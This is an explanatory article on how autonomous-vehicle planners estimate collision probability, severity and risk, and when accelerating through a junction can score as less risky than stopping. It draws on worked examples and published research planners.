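# How self-driving cars compare the risk of stopping with the risk of accelerating

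## What choice does the planner face, and what does it mean by risk?

A program called the planner controls how a self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates. Many times a second, it works out several movements the car could make over the next few seconds and selects one. It can do this by estimating the risk of each movement and choosing the one with the lowest. Sometimes accelerating has the lowest estimated risk, because the car would clear a junction before anyone else reached it. Engineers call the car the planner controls the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the traffic around it.

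*Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025), a blog post by a PhD student at the University of York, comes with a simple worked example of the choice. A self-driving car is four seconds from the middle of a junction, and a truck is approaching. The car can accelerate, keep its speed or stop. A decision matrix rates each action for safety and for performance, which at a junction mostly means not waiting. Each rating is a range, which suits this case because the truck's exact arrival time is uncertain.

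The conflict zone is the patch of road that both vehicles intend to cross. They can collide there only if both are in it at once, so the three actions differ in when, or whether, the ego vehicle enters it. Accelerating is meant to get the ego vehicle out before the truck enters. Stopping keeps the ego vehicle out of the zone, and keeping speed leaves the timing unchanged.

York's example treats stopping as removing the collision risk. If stopping carries no risk, accelerating can't be safer, so the only reason to go first is better performance. Whether stopping is actually risk-free is a separate question, and the safety comparison depends on the answer.

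The planner also has limited time to choose. The example sets deadlines of two and three seconds, and a braking calculation shows why a junction imposes deadlines. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the stop line is 8 metres before the middle of the junction. Four seconds from the middle, the car is about 56 metres away from it and 48 metres from the line. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 34 metres, or roughly 2.4 seconds, before it can no longer stop at the line. The option to accelerate is lost more gradually, because the longer the planner waits, the less time extra speed has to open a gap.

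Then the example adds a motorbike hidden behind the truck, which changes the answer. The truck's position and speed are the same, but a movement timed to miss it may now hit the motorbike, which the sensors have not detected. Bin Firoz points out that skilled human drivers fill such gaps from experience, for instance by suspecting that a pedestrian is behind a stopped bus. An automated vehicle has no such instinct, so any caution about hidden traffic must come from its calculations.

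### From sensors to a plan

Bin Firoz sorts driving decisions by time scale. Strategic decisions, such as choosing a route, cover minutes to hours. Operational decisions, such as pressing the brake pedal, take milliseconds to seconds. Tactical decisions, such as whether to merge, overtake or give way, fall between the two, and the junction choice is one of these. A tactical decision depends on the software's entire existing interpretation of the scene, including any errors in it.

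*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the classic design as five modules that work in sequence. Sensing gathers raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception turns the data into objects and lanes. Prediction, done by software called the predictor, forecasts where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the ego vehicle, and control turns them into steering, throttle and braking. For the York truck, sensing would produce a cluster of laser returns, which perception would turn into a box labelled "truck" with a position and a speed. Prediction would forecast when the box reaches the junction, planning would compare going with stopping, and control would apply the accelerator or the brake.

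Errors can pass from each stage of this chain to the next. Kapse describes a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially a collision. Bin Firoz mentions software that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, or that locates a person on the pavement who is actually in the road. The planner would have no sign that its input was false in any of these cases.

The predictor usually passes on several possible futures. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, it produces a set of possible paths for each road user and estimates how likely each path is. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* shows such a set for a truck at a three-way intersection, which is very close to the York situation. The system forecasts up to about eight seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second.

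Not every car keeps the five modules separate. Kapse contrasts modular designs with end-to-end ones, in which a single neural network maps sensor data to driving commands, and with hybrids of the two. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, uses a design in between. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one large model fuses the sensor data, predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the car, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if one risks a collision. Neither post gives the quantity the model uses to choose between trajectories, so the details of how a planner compares them have to come from research planners, whose formulas are published.

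### How a planner generates and replaces trajectories

Planners compare trajectories, which are the car's positions and speeds over the next few seconds. Stopping is a manoeuvre, a kind of action, and it has many possible trajectories because the car can brake early and gently or late and hard.

*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method. The planner first picks a range of end states, which combine keeping the current speed, speeding up or yielding with staying in the lane, changing lane or nudging sideways. It draws a smooth curve from the car's present state to each end state, then discards the curves that the car could not physically drive or that break the limits on collision. It gives each remaining curve a penalty score and chooses the one with the lowest. The car carries out only the first control input for that curve, and the planner then repeats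 the process with fresh observations.

Current systems do this on a large scale. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that a team at the Korean university KAIST entered in a simulated driving challenge. The planner picks from a fixed set of 8,192 trajectories distilled from recorded driving. A neural network scores them all for collision, staying on the drivable area, progress along the route and likeness to human driving, then rescores the best 256. A filter penalises candidates that leave the road or overlap a detected object. The planner outputs 40 positions and headings, one every tenth of a second for four seconds. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to make 262,144 candidates, then narrows them to 400 for close scoring.

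A planner does not have to base its final choice on risk. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee et al., 2025) describes a planner from the company Motional that has driven on real roads. It searches for a set of safe candidate trajectories and then selects the one most like human driving.

However a planner scores its options, it soon compares them again. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that FrenetiX, an open research planner, computes a new trajectory at every control cycle, even when nothing calls for a different one. If the York car's planner updated ten times a second, as the Zoox predictor does, it would make about forty comparisons before the car reached the middle of the junction. Any later cycle can cancel a decision to accelerate while there is still room to brake. After that, the planner keeps comparing options, but stopping before the junction is no longer one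 of them.

### Probability, severity and risk

Collision probability is the estimated chance that a trajectory ends in a collision within the time the planner looks ahead. Severity is how much harm a given collision would do. Planners often model it from impact speed, the masses of the two parties and the point of impact. Risk puts the two together. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define it as expected severity, which means the severity of each possible outcome, weighted by how probable that outcome is, and added up:

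$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity, which is zero if nobody collides. When there is only one kind of collision to consider, the sum is a single product. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses that form, with harm on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). For example, a trajectory with a 1% chance of a collision of severity 0.4 has a risk of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004.

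Some authors use "risk" to mean only collision probability, without severity. If every collision counts as equally bad, leaving severity out doesn't change the ranking. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that a constant severity leaves only the probability to compute. Otherwise the rankings can differ, because a likely scrape may carry less risk than an unlikely crash at high speed.

All of these figures are estimates. The true risk of crossing in front of the truck depends on what the truck driver is about to do and on what is behind the truck. Predicted risk is the planner's estimate of that true risk, based on what the sensors and predictor supply. In the York example, the motorbike is part of the true risk from the start, but it is part of the predicted risk only if the software detects it or allows for traffic it cannot detect.

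The estimate also covers only the time up to the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the planner looks. The KAIST planner looks four seconds ahead. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) shows junction and merging examples with a two-second horizon. If a car is four seconds from the middle of a junction and keeps a constant speed, a two-second trajectory ends halfway there, so a crash in the middle adds nothing to its estimated risk. A four-second trajectory reaches the middle but ends before the car has left the conflict zone.

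### The lowest-predicted-risk rule

The rule under study fits in a sentence: compute the predicted risk of each available manoeuvre, and execute the one with the lowest. In symbols,

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m \in M} \hat{R}(m)$$

where $M$ is the set of manoeuvres the ego vehicle can still perform, $\hat{R}(m)$ is the predicted risk of manoeuvre $m$, and $m^*$ is the manoeuvre it executes. Since one manoeuvre covers many trajectories, the natural figure for "accelerate" is that of the least risky way of accelerating. The rule looks only at the order of the figures. A manoeuvre wins by a hair exactly as it wins by a mile, and it wins even if every option on the list is dangerous. Lost time and passenger comfort play no part.

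Two other rules look similar and use the same estimates. One rejects any manoeuvre whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and needs another criterion to choose among the rest. The other chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest weighted sum of risk, delay and discomfort. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* is close to the second rule, because it trades risk against travel efficiency.

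Invented figures for a junction like the York one show how the rules give different answers. The probabilities are far higher than anyone would accept in ordinary traffic, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The weighted sum leaves out discomfort.

| Manoeuvre | Collision probability | Severity | Predicted risk | Delay penalty | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1% | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
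| Keep speed | 4% | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Stop | 1.5% | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

A planner that chooses the lowest predicted risk stops the car, at a risk of 0.003. One that minimized only collision probability would accelerate. A risk threshold of 0.005 rules out keeping speed but allows stopping or accelerating, so the planner needs another criterion, perhaps progress, to choose between them. A planner that uses the weighted sum accelerates, because the delay penalty outweighs the small advantage of stopping.

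Real planners mix these rules. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built uses all three. It sets a maximum acceptable risk and allows a trajectory above that level only when there is no alternative. Among valid trajectories, it minimises a weighted combination of risk, comfort and mobility (getting to the destination quickly). If every trajectory breaks the risk limit or ends in a collision, the planner drops comfort and mobility and minimises the risk cost alone until valid trajectories reappear. This fallback is nearly the same as the lowest-predicted-risk rule, except that the risk cost blends several principles for sharing risk among road users. So a car that balances risk against delay on an ordinary day may still apply the strict rule in an emergency.

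If we use York's assumption that stopping has a predicted risk of zero in the same table, the lowest-predicted-risk rule still stops the car, but by a wider margin. The weighted-sum rule now stops the car instead of accelerating, because the sum is 0.003 for stopping, all of it from delay, and 0.004 for accelerating.

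## How is the risk of each manoeuvre estimated?

The last table used invented figures, but a real planner has to calculate its own. The simplest methods need only the positions and velocities of two road users. More complete methods also account for the chance of a crash over a whole trajectory, the harm the crash would do, and uncertainty about where the other road user will be. Each addition needs more input and more computing time, which is limited for a planner that compares its options ten times a second.

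### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For a car closing on something straight ahead, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car doing 13.9 metres per second, 28 metres from a stationary van, has a time to collision of about two seconds. The measure is calculated from the positions and velocities of both vehicles, plus their outlines if their paths cross. It does not account for uncertainty, the severity of the crash or anything either driver might do to avoid it.

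The measure is very common. Two test suites for planners, nuPlan and NAVSIM, rely on it, and several countries have written it into regulations or technical standards (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*).

At a crossing, though, a tiny error in the truck's estimated speed can switch the time to collision between a few seconds and infinity. Suppose the York car and the truck would both reach the conflict zone in four seconds. The time to collision is then a little under four seconds. If the truck would instead pass just behind the car, there is no predicted collision, and the time to collision is infinite.

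Cheng and colleagues describe two distortions in time to collision. First, scenes with the same time to collision can differ greatly in how hard the crash is to avoid. Two cars may both be two seconds from impact, but one heading for the corner of a parked van can get clear with slight steering, while one heading for the middle of a lorry parked across the road can't. Second, the measure can reach its most dangerous value just before a conflict resolves, then jump to infinity. In one recorded merge at an intersection, a car braked to let another go first. Two versions of time to collision adapted to two-dimensional movement fell as low as 1.37 and 1.64 seconds, although at that moment the cars needed only 0.07 metres per second squared of extra acceleration to miss each other.

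That last figure is the measure they propose instead, evasive acceleration. It is the smallest constant acceleration, in any direction, that would turn a collision course into a miss:

$$\mathrm{EA} = \min_{\mathbf{a}} \|\mathbf{a}\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{r}_0(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{a}s^2 \notin C \ \text{ for all } 0 \le s \le T$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_0(s)$ is the position of one road user relative to the other $s$ seconds from now if neither reacts, $C$ is the set of relative positions at which their outlines overlap, and $T$ is how far ahead the calculation extends. The acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ is also relative, so it makes no difference which of the two brakes or swerves. In the merge, evasive acceleration rose to 1.21 metres per second squared and started to fall once the yielding car was braking hard enough. In a side-on crash in Hunan, China, it was 1.25 at 1.7 seconds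 before impact and 31.97 at 0.1 seconds before, more than the tyres of both vehicles could supply together.

The team compared the measures on 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 recorded conflicts that ended harmlessly. They set each measure's alarm threshold so that only about 0.5% of the harmless conflicts would trigger it. In the median crash, evasive acceleration gave a lasting warning 1.1 seconds ahead, compared with 0.3 seconds for time to collision and 0.5 seconds for the better of its two-dimensional versions. The test may favour evasive acceleration somewhat, because an encounter counted as a conflict only if at least one version of time to collision was five seconds or less. The comparison group is therefore full of encounters that already look dangerous by time to collision.

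Evasive acceleration still handles only two road users at a time. It treats swerving as no harder than braking, although a car in a narrow lane may have no room to swerve. It also leaves out the severity of a collision. A planner can't multiply it by severity to get a risk, because that calculation needs a probability and evasive acceleration measures effort.

### Collision probability at one instant

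The predictor can describe another vehicle's future position as a probability distribution, such as a bell curve around the most likely spot, with a second curve for its heading. The usual simplification is that the ego vehicle's own position is known exactly. For any one instant, the collision probability is the part of the distribution in which the two outlines overlap:

$$P = \int_{A} p(x, y, \theta)\, dx\, dy\, d\theta$$

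In this integral, $x$ and $y$ are the other vehicle's position relative to the ego vehicle, $\theta$ is its heading, $p$ is the probability density, and $A$ is the set of positions and headings at which the vehicles overlap. The result depends heavily on $p$. For example, when the other vehicle's position is very uncertain, the distribution can spread beyond the area of overlap and lower the result, which is called probability dilution.

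For two rectangles at uncertain angles, the region $A$ is complicated and the integral generally has no exact formula. The standard workaround is Monte Carlo sampling. The planner draws thousands of random positions and headings from the distribution, checks each for overlap, and takes the share that overlap as the probability. This works for any shape and distribution, but it is slow, and the result varies slightly between runs.

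Approximating vehicles' shapes with circles makes the collision probability much quicker to calculate, because two circles overlap if their centres are no further apart than the sum of their radii, whichever way the vehicles face. In *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (2024), Tolksdorf, Birkner and colleagues timed the simplest case, one circle against another, on a laptop. Sampling 10,000 positions took 56 milliseconds, and solving the integral numerically took 0.17 milliseconds.

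One circle is a poor likeness of a car, so the method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. For a vehicle of length $l$ and width $w$, the smallest radius at which $N$ equally spaced circles cover the whole rectangle is

$$r = \sqrt{\left(\frac{l}{2N}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^2}$$

Covering a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide with two circles requires a radius of 1.5 metres, so the circles extend about half a metre beyond each side. Three circles extend only 0.25 metres beyond each side, but they stick out a little further than two circles at the front and back.

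The method overestimates because the circles bulge beyond the vehicles' real outlines. Whenever the outlines overlap, the circles do too, but the circles can also overlap when the vehicles would narrowly miss. The region of integration therefore contains all of $A$ and some extra, which can only raise the total because a probability density is never negative. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* for two vehicles covered with circles, with the other vehicle's heading uncertain as well as its position.

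Engineers prefer an estimate that errs high. If a planner rejects any trajectory with a collision probability above, say, 1%, an estimate that is too low might lead it to accept a dangerous trajectory, while one that is too high only makes it reject a few acceptable ones. Random sampling doesn't guarantee that the estimate will err high. Circles drawn inside the rectangle give a matching lower limit, and in the 2024 junction simulations the upper and lower limits were never more than 8 percentage points apart.

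The guarantee is less helpful to a planner that ranks its options. Suppose accelerating has a true collision probability of 1.2%, stopping has 1.0%, and the crashes would be equally severe. Estimates of 1.3% for accelerating and 1.5% for stopping are both on the safe side, but the planner would choose to accelerate. This could happen because the size of the overestimate depends on how the vehicles meet. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, two circles per vehicle did almost as well as four when the vehicles crossed at a junction. When the vehicles passed each other in opposite directions, where it matters more that the circles bulge half a metre beyond the vehicle, the results for two and three circles differed by up to about 10 percentage points. Using more than three brought no real improvement. Calculating the probability with three circles per vehicle was also about 23 times as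 fast as sampling 10,000 positions.

### From single instants to a whole trajectory

A planner comparing manoeuvres needs the probability of a crash at any point during each trajectory, and it can't get this by adding up the probabilities at each instant. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a truck hits the ego vehicle. Predicted vehicles pass through each other, so in a collision their outlines overlap for a while, say half a second. A planner that checks every tenth of a second counts the same 20% five times and gets 100%, or 200% if it checks twice as often.

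Treating the five checks as independent chances is also wrong, because it gives $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, instead of 20%. Taking the highest figure gives the right answer here, but it would give 10% instead of 20% if half of the possible crashes happened early and the other half happened after those overlaps had ended. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (Altendorfer and Wilkmann, 2017) cites an air-traffic simulation in which the highest overlap probability differed from the probability of entering the boundary by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

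Altendorfer and Wilkmann, engineers at the car-parts maker ZF, start from the question "What is the probability of collision within the next three seconds?" Their solution is to count entries. A crash begins when the other vehicle crosses the ego vehicle's outline from outside to inside, and that moment happens once however long the overlap lasts. For the front edge of the ego vehicle, the rate of entries at time $t$ is

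$$\mu(t) = \int_{\text{edge}} \int_{v > 0} v\, p_t(x_0, y, v)\, dv\, dy$$

Here $x_0$ is the position of the front edge, $y$ runs along it, and $v$ is the other vehicle's speed towards it. The rate is like the flow of people through a doorway, which depends on how densely they are packed at the door and how fast they are walking through. The planner adds the rates for all four sides and integrates the sum over the period of interest.

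The result is the expected number of entries, which can't be lower than the probability of at least one. It is higher only if the other vehicle could enter more than once, for instance by clipping a corner, leaving and coming back. To test the method, Altendorfer and Wilkmann simulated three million trajectories from each of two starting positions, one straight ahead of the car and the other ahead and to the right. About 64% of the first set and 74% of the second ended in a collision. The simulated rates stayed within the calculated limit and often came close to it.

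This method requires the predictor to supply the distribution of velocities as well as positions. It also treats the other vehicle as a point, so for a full-sized vehicle the engineers run the calculation for representative points, such as its corners, and use the riskiest one.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long things last before some event, offers a related formula. It uses a rate called the hazard, $h(t)$, which applies only to the futures in which no crash has happened yet. If $S(t)$ is the share of futures still free of a crash, that share shrinks at the rate $h(t)S(t)$. Solving this gives $S(t)$ as the exponential of minus the summed hazard, so the probability of a crash by time $T$ is

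$$P(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\, dt\right)$$

A four-second trajectory through a junction might have a crash hazard of 0.02 per second for the first two seconds, 0.10 per second for one second in the conflict zone, and 0.04 per second for the last second. The summed hazard is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.18, so the probability of a crash is $1 - e^{-0.18}$, or about 16.5%. This is lower than 18% because the hazard at each moment applies only if the car hasn't already crashed. The difference is negligible for small risks, since a summed hazard of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%.

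The entry rate from ZF differs slightly from a hazard because it covers all futures, including those in which a crash has already happened. If the planner puts the entry rate into the survival formula, the result is no longer guaranteed to overestimate the risk. For example, if the summed entry rate is 0.18 and there are no repeat entries, the true probability is exactly 18%, but the formula gives 16.5%.

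### Adding severity

In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, from January 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues extend their circle method from collision probability to risk by weighting each possible overlap by its severity:

$$R = \int_{B} s(\theta, v_e, v_o)\, p(x, y, \theta, v_o)\, dx\, dy\, d\theta\, dv_o$$

The ego vehicle's speed $v_e$ is known, but the other vehicle's speed $v_o$ is now uncertain too. The set $B$ contains the cases in which the vehicles overlap. This gives the risk at one instant, so the risks at different instants still have to be combined.

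For the severity $s$ they use a model based on kinetic energy:

$$s = w\, \frac{m_e m_o}{2(m_e + m_o)}\, q$$

The two masses are $m_e$ and $m_o$, the weight $w$ depends on which parts of the vehicles touch, and $q$ depends on the type of collision:

| Collision | Speed term $q$ |
|---|---|
| Head-on | $v_e^2 + v_o^2$ |
| Ego vehicle drives into the other's side | $v_e^2$ |
| Other vehicle drives into the ego vehicle's side | $v_o^2$ |
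| Ego vehicle runs into the other's rear | $v_e^2 - v_o^2$ |
| Other vehicle runs into the ego vehicle's rear | $v_o^2 - v_e^2$ |

The circles that touch show what type of crash it is. With three circles per vehicle, contact between one vehicle's front circle and the other's middle circle is a side impact, and contact between two front circles is a head-on crash. In their example, Tolksdorf and colleagues give front-to-middle contact a weight of 20, front-to-front contact 5 and every other pairing 1. If several pairs touch at once, the researchers average the severities. This gives a single figure for the whole crash and does not show how the harm is divided among the people involved.

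At the York junction, the model's speed term depends only on the speed of the vehicle that hits the other. That is the truck if the car accelerates and the truck still catches its side, and the car if it brakes too late and drives into the truck's side. If the truck is travelling at 13.9 metres per second in the first case and the car has slowed to 5 metres per second in the second, the speed terms are 193 and 25. Accelerating would then have the same risk as braking if its collision probability were about one-eighth as high.

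Some of the speed terms are questionable as physics. When two vehicles collide and end up moving together, the energy lost depends on the square of their closing speed. For a rear-end crash that is $(v_o - v_e)^2$, but the model uses $v_o^2 - v_e^2$, which can be much larger. If the ego vehicle has braked to 10 metres per second and a car doing 13.9 runs into it, the model's speed term is 93, while the square of the closing speed is 15. Judged by energy lost, the model therefore overstates the severity of this crash about sixfold, before any weighting, and it understates the severity of head-on crashes. The paper presents the model as an example, and a planner could use a different one in the same integral.

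The paper tests the method on five simulated collisions. In three of them, a car travelling at 13.89 metres per second hits a stationary ego vehicle from the side. The risk peaks at about 121,000 weighted joules for an impact at the middle, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the rear. These figures partly reflect the chosen weights, and the paper doesn't check them against a reference value. The proof that the circles overestimate applies only to the probability, because averaging severities can make the risk estimate too high or too low.

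On a laptop, one risk estimate took 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 with three. Including severity added less than 0.01 milliseconds to the time for the probability alone. Using three circles also requires several seconds of setup, which the planner can do before the journey starts. Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that the method is fast enough for planning in real time, which is true for a planner that refines a few trajectories. But if each estimate takes 0.43 milliseconds, a computer making them one at a time can make only about 230 in a tenth of a second. That is enough for five trajectories of 40 positions each, against one other vehicle. A planner that samples thousands of candidate trajectories would need a faster method.

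### Learning risk from data

Engineers can also train a model to estimate risk directly from examples. The model takes the state of the scene, such as the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles, perhaps with a planned trajectory, and outputs an estimated probability of a collision. During training, the software compares each output with what happened and adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. A confident wrong answer therefore receives a much larger penalty than an uncertain one. The KAIST planner's neural network produces a collision score of this general kind for every candidate trajectory.

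Cheng and colleagues used a very small model of this type to compare risk measures. They fitted a curve that converts a single measure into the probability of a crash, then tested it on cases left out of the fitting. At 1.5 seconds before impact, knowing the evasive acceleration removed 54.5% of the uncertainty about whether a crash would follow, compared with 16.7% for time to collision. A neural network can use far more than one measure, so it can pick up patterns that no engineer has written into a formula.

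Once trained, such a model is quick, and it needs neither a formula for overlapping shapes nor an explicit distribution of positions. However, its estimates depend on the examples it was trained on. Because crashes are rare, the training data usually contain a much higher share of them than normal driving does. In the dataset for this comparison, 658 of 41,075 cases were crashes, or 1.6%. A model trained on that mix will give probabilities that are much too high for ordinary traffic unless they are corrected. It might still rank the manoeuvres correctly, but a fixed risk threshold would not correspond to the actual probability of a crash. Tolksdorf and colleagues object more broadly that risk formulas fitted to data are not guaranteed to represent uncertainty correctly, and that it is unclear how well they work outside the data used to tune them.

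### A car that selects the least risky manoeuvre

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, combined these pieces in a test car. They designed the system for four common types of car-pedestrian collision, which accounted for 75.4% of the 1,541 pedestrians killed or severely injured in a study of German crash data. In normal driving, the system steers and a human driver controls the speed. When it predicts a collision, it compares carrying on, emergency braking and swerving within the lane, and selects the trajectory with the lowest estimated risk. Accelerating is not one of the options.

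The car detects pedestrians with cameras and radar. If it has seen a pedestrian fewer than three times, it assumes that the person will keep walking at the same velocity. From the third sighting on, a neural network predicts the person's path. The team also trained a version of the network to cope with poor sensor data. When they added realistic noise, the standard network's error in predicting a pedestrian's position 1.1 seconds ahead rose by 461%, while the other version's rose by 65%.

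For each instant of a trajectory, the system draws possible pedestrian positions at random and finds the share that overlap with three circles covering the car. It multiplies this share by a severity based on the difference between the car's kinetic energy and the pedestrian's. Because the car is so much heavier, this difference is almost entirely the car's energy, so severity falls close to zero once the car has stopped. The total risk is the sum of these products over all the instants. As the ghost-truck example shows, this sum counts a long overlap many times, so it isn't a true expected severity. It can still rank trajectories, but the ranking depends on how long a predicted overlap lasts as well as on how harmful it would be.

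If braking and steering are equally risky, the system brakes. Once it starts braking, it continues until the car has stopped and the way ahead is clear.

In simulation, the team compared their probability-based method with one based on distance, in which risk falls as the pedestrian gets further away but never reaches zero. The distance method steered too often, because steering increased the gap to the pedestrian. When the pedestrian was in line with the middle of the car, where braking was usually best, the probability-based method did better at every level of uncertainty. The two methods made similar decisions when the pedestrian was in line with the car's front corner.

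A preliminary check limited both methods. The system calculates risks only if the pedestrian's single most likely path leads to a collision, so the check is all or nothing, like time to collision. When Tolksdorf and colleagues removed the check from the simulation, their method handled uncertain predictions much better. The distance method couldn't work without the check, because its risk never fell to zero and the car would have braked for a pedestrian at any distance.

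On the test track, the car drove at 13.8 metres per second, about 50 km/h, towards a pedestrian dummy that came out from behind an obstruction. When the car had room to stop, it avoided the dummy by braking in 64.7% of runs. With the obstruction closer to the road, the dummy appeared too late for braking to work, and the car steered around it in 88.2% of runs. In a third set-up, the dummy passed just in front of the car without being on a collision course, and the car reacted unnecessarily half the time. The team had tuned the system to be cautious and expected many false alarms at such close range.

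The system ran fast enough for these tests. On average, a steering trajectory took 0.18 milliseconds to generate and 0.93 milliseconds to score, which allowed about 120 trajectories in each 200-millisecond planning cycle. The average trajectory lasted 3.2 seconds, in steps of 20 milliseconds. If the system scored every step, it spent about 6 microseconds on each, so it probably drew few random samples per step.

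In each run, the researchers allowed the car only one type of emergency manoeuvre. Braking avoided more collisions than steering when the dummy was visible early, but fewer when it appeared late. At the shortest distance, only one steering run succeeded. When braking failed to prevent a collision, it still reduced the impact speed. When steering failed, the dummy hit the side of the car instead of the front. In the crash data, pedestrians struck by a car's side one metre behind the front were about half as likely to be killed or severely injured as those struck by the front.

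## When does accelerating come out as less risky than stopping?

The test car in the last section could brake or swerve, but it did not evaluate accelerating as an option. The main argument for accelerating is that a faster car leaves the conflict zone sooner, so other traffic has less time to hit it there.

### Less time in the conflict zone

Let $L$ be the length of the conflict zone plus the length of the ego vehicle. The car travels this distance between its front bumper entering the zone and its rear bumper leaving it, so at speed $v$ the crossing takes $L/v$. If vehicles on the other road arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the chance that at least one arrives during the crossing is

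$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda L/v} \approx \frac{\lambda L}{v}$$

The approximation is good when $P$ is small. Suppose $L$ is 20 metres and a vehicle arrives every 20 seconds on average. At 10 metres per second the crossing takes two seconds, and $P$ is 9.5%. At 20 metres per second it takes one second, and $P$ is 4.9%.

These are probabilities of a conflict, meaning someone has to brake or swerve to avoid a crash. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses an older estimate of one crash for every 2,040 conflicts between vehicles driving straight across each other's paths. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the example is about 0.005% at the lower speed and 0.002% at the higher one.

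Leich, Nippold and colleagues (2023), in *Physical models of traffic safety at crossings*, derive a similar relationship for two streams of traffic. They multiply the share of time that each stream occupies the crossing area, which gives a conflict probability proportional to

$$\frac{q_1 q_2}{v_1 v_2}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the flows in vehicles per second, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds. Their simulations agreed with the formula in light traffic. In heavier traffic, vehicles hold each other up and the simple relationship breaks down. Crash records offer little help in checking the effect of speed, because researchers almost never have speed data for intersections.

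The formula for a single crossing also makes some strong assumptions. The ego vehicle keeps a constant speed and doesn't time its entry to fit a gap. The cross traffic arrives independently of the ego vehicle and doesn't slow down for it. The formula also leaves out the risk of hitting a vehicle already in the zone when the ego vehicle arrives. Extra speed doesn't reduce that risk, so the total risk falls more slowly than $1/v$.

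Crossing an intersection faster can reduce the risk of a side collision only if there is cross traffic. *Automatic Estimation of the Exposure to Lateral Collision in Signalized Intersections* (2010) therefore measures exposure to side collisions as the time vehicles spend in the conflict zone while at least one road user is on the cross-traffic approach.

### Adding severity

Driving faster makes a crash less likely but more harmful. If cross traffic moves at speed $u$ and the vehicles meet at right angles, the square of their closing speed is $v^2 + u^2$. Suppose severity grows in proportion to this. Multiplying it by the $1/v$ from the collision probability gives an expected harm $H$ that varies as

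$$H(v) \propto \frac{v^2 + u^2}{v} = v + \frac{u^2}{v}$$

The slope of this curve is $1 - u^2/v^2$, which is zero when $v = u$. Accelerating reduces expected harm below that speed and increases it above, so the least harmful speed for crossing is the speed of the cross traffic.

With cross traffic at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), the expression equals 43.6 when the self-driving car is moving at 5 metres per second, 29.3 at 10, 27.8 at 13.9 and 29.7 at 20. Speeding up from 5 to 10 metres per second cuts expected harm by a third, but between 10 and 20 it hardly changes. The argument for accelerating is therefore much stronger for a car crossing a fast road slowly than for one already moving at about the speed of the traffic.

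A different severity model can remove the minimum. In the energy-based model from the last section, the severity of a side impact depends only on the speed of the striking vehicle. If the striking vehicle is always the cross traffic, expected harm varies as $u^2/v$, so going faster always reduces expected harm in this model.

The calculation also compares only different ways of crossing, so it can't show that crossing is safer than stopping.

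### When the planner can see what is coming

The planner can often see the other vehicle and forecast when it will arrive, instead of treating the cross traffic as random.

Shetty and colleagues analyse a driver running a red light, using the layout of a junction in North Bethesda, Maryland. The self-driving car crosses its stop line just as its light turns green. The conflict zone starts 16 metres past the line, and the car has to travel 32 metres from the line to clear it. The other driver, at 10 metres per second, takes 1.7 seconds to cross the zone. If that driver reaches the zone two seconds after the light changes, their formula predicts a conflict for any constant speed between 4.3 and 16 metres per second. At higher speeds the self-driving car clears the zone before the other driver arrives, and at lower speeds it arrives after the other driver has left.

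A car doing 15 metres per second is just inside the dangerous range. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared would carry it the full 32 metres in two seconds. To stop before the zone, it would have to brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. Accelerating looks much easier, but it leaves no margin. If the other driver arrives a tenth of a second early, the last 1.7 metres of the car are still in the way. Braking doesn't depend on a forecast of when the other driver will arrive, because it keeps the car out of the zone.

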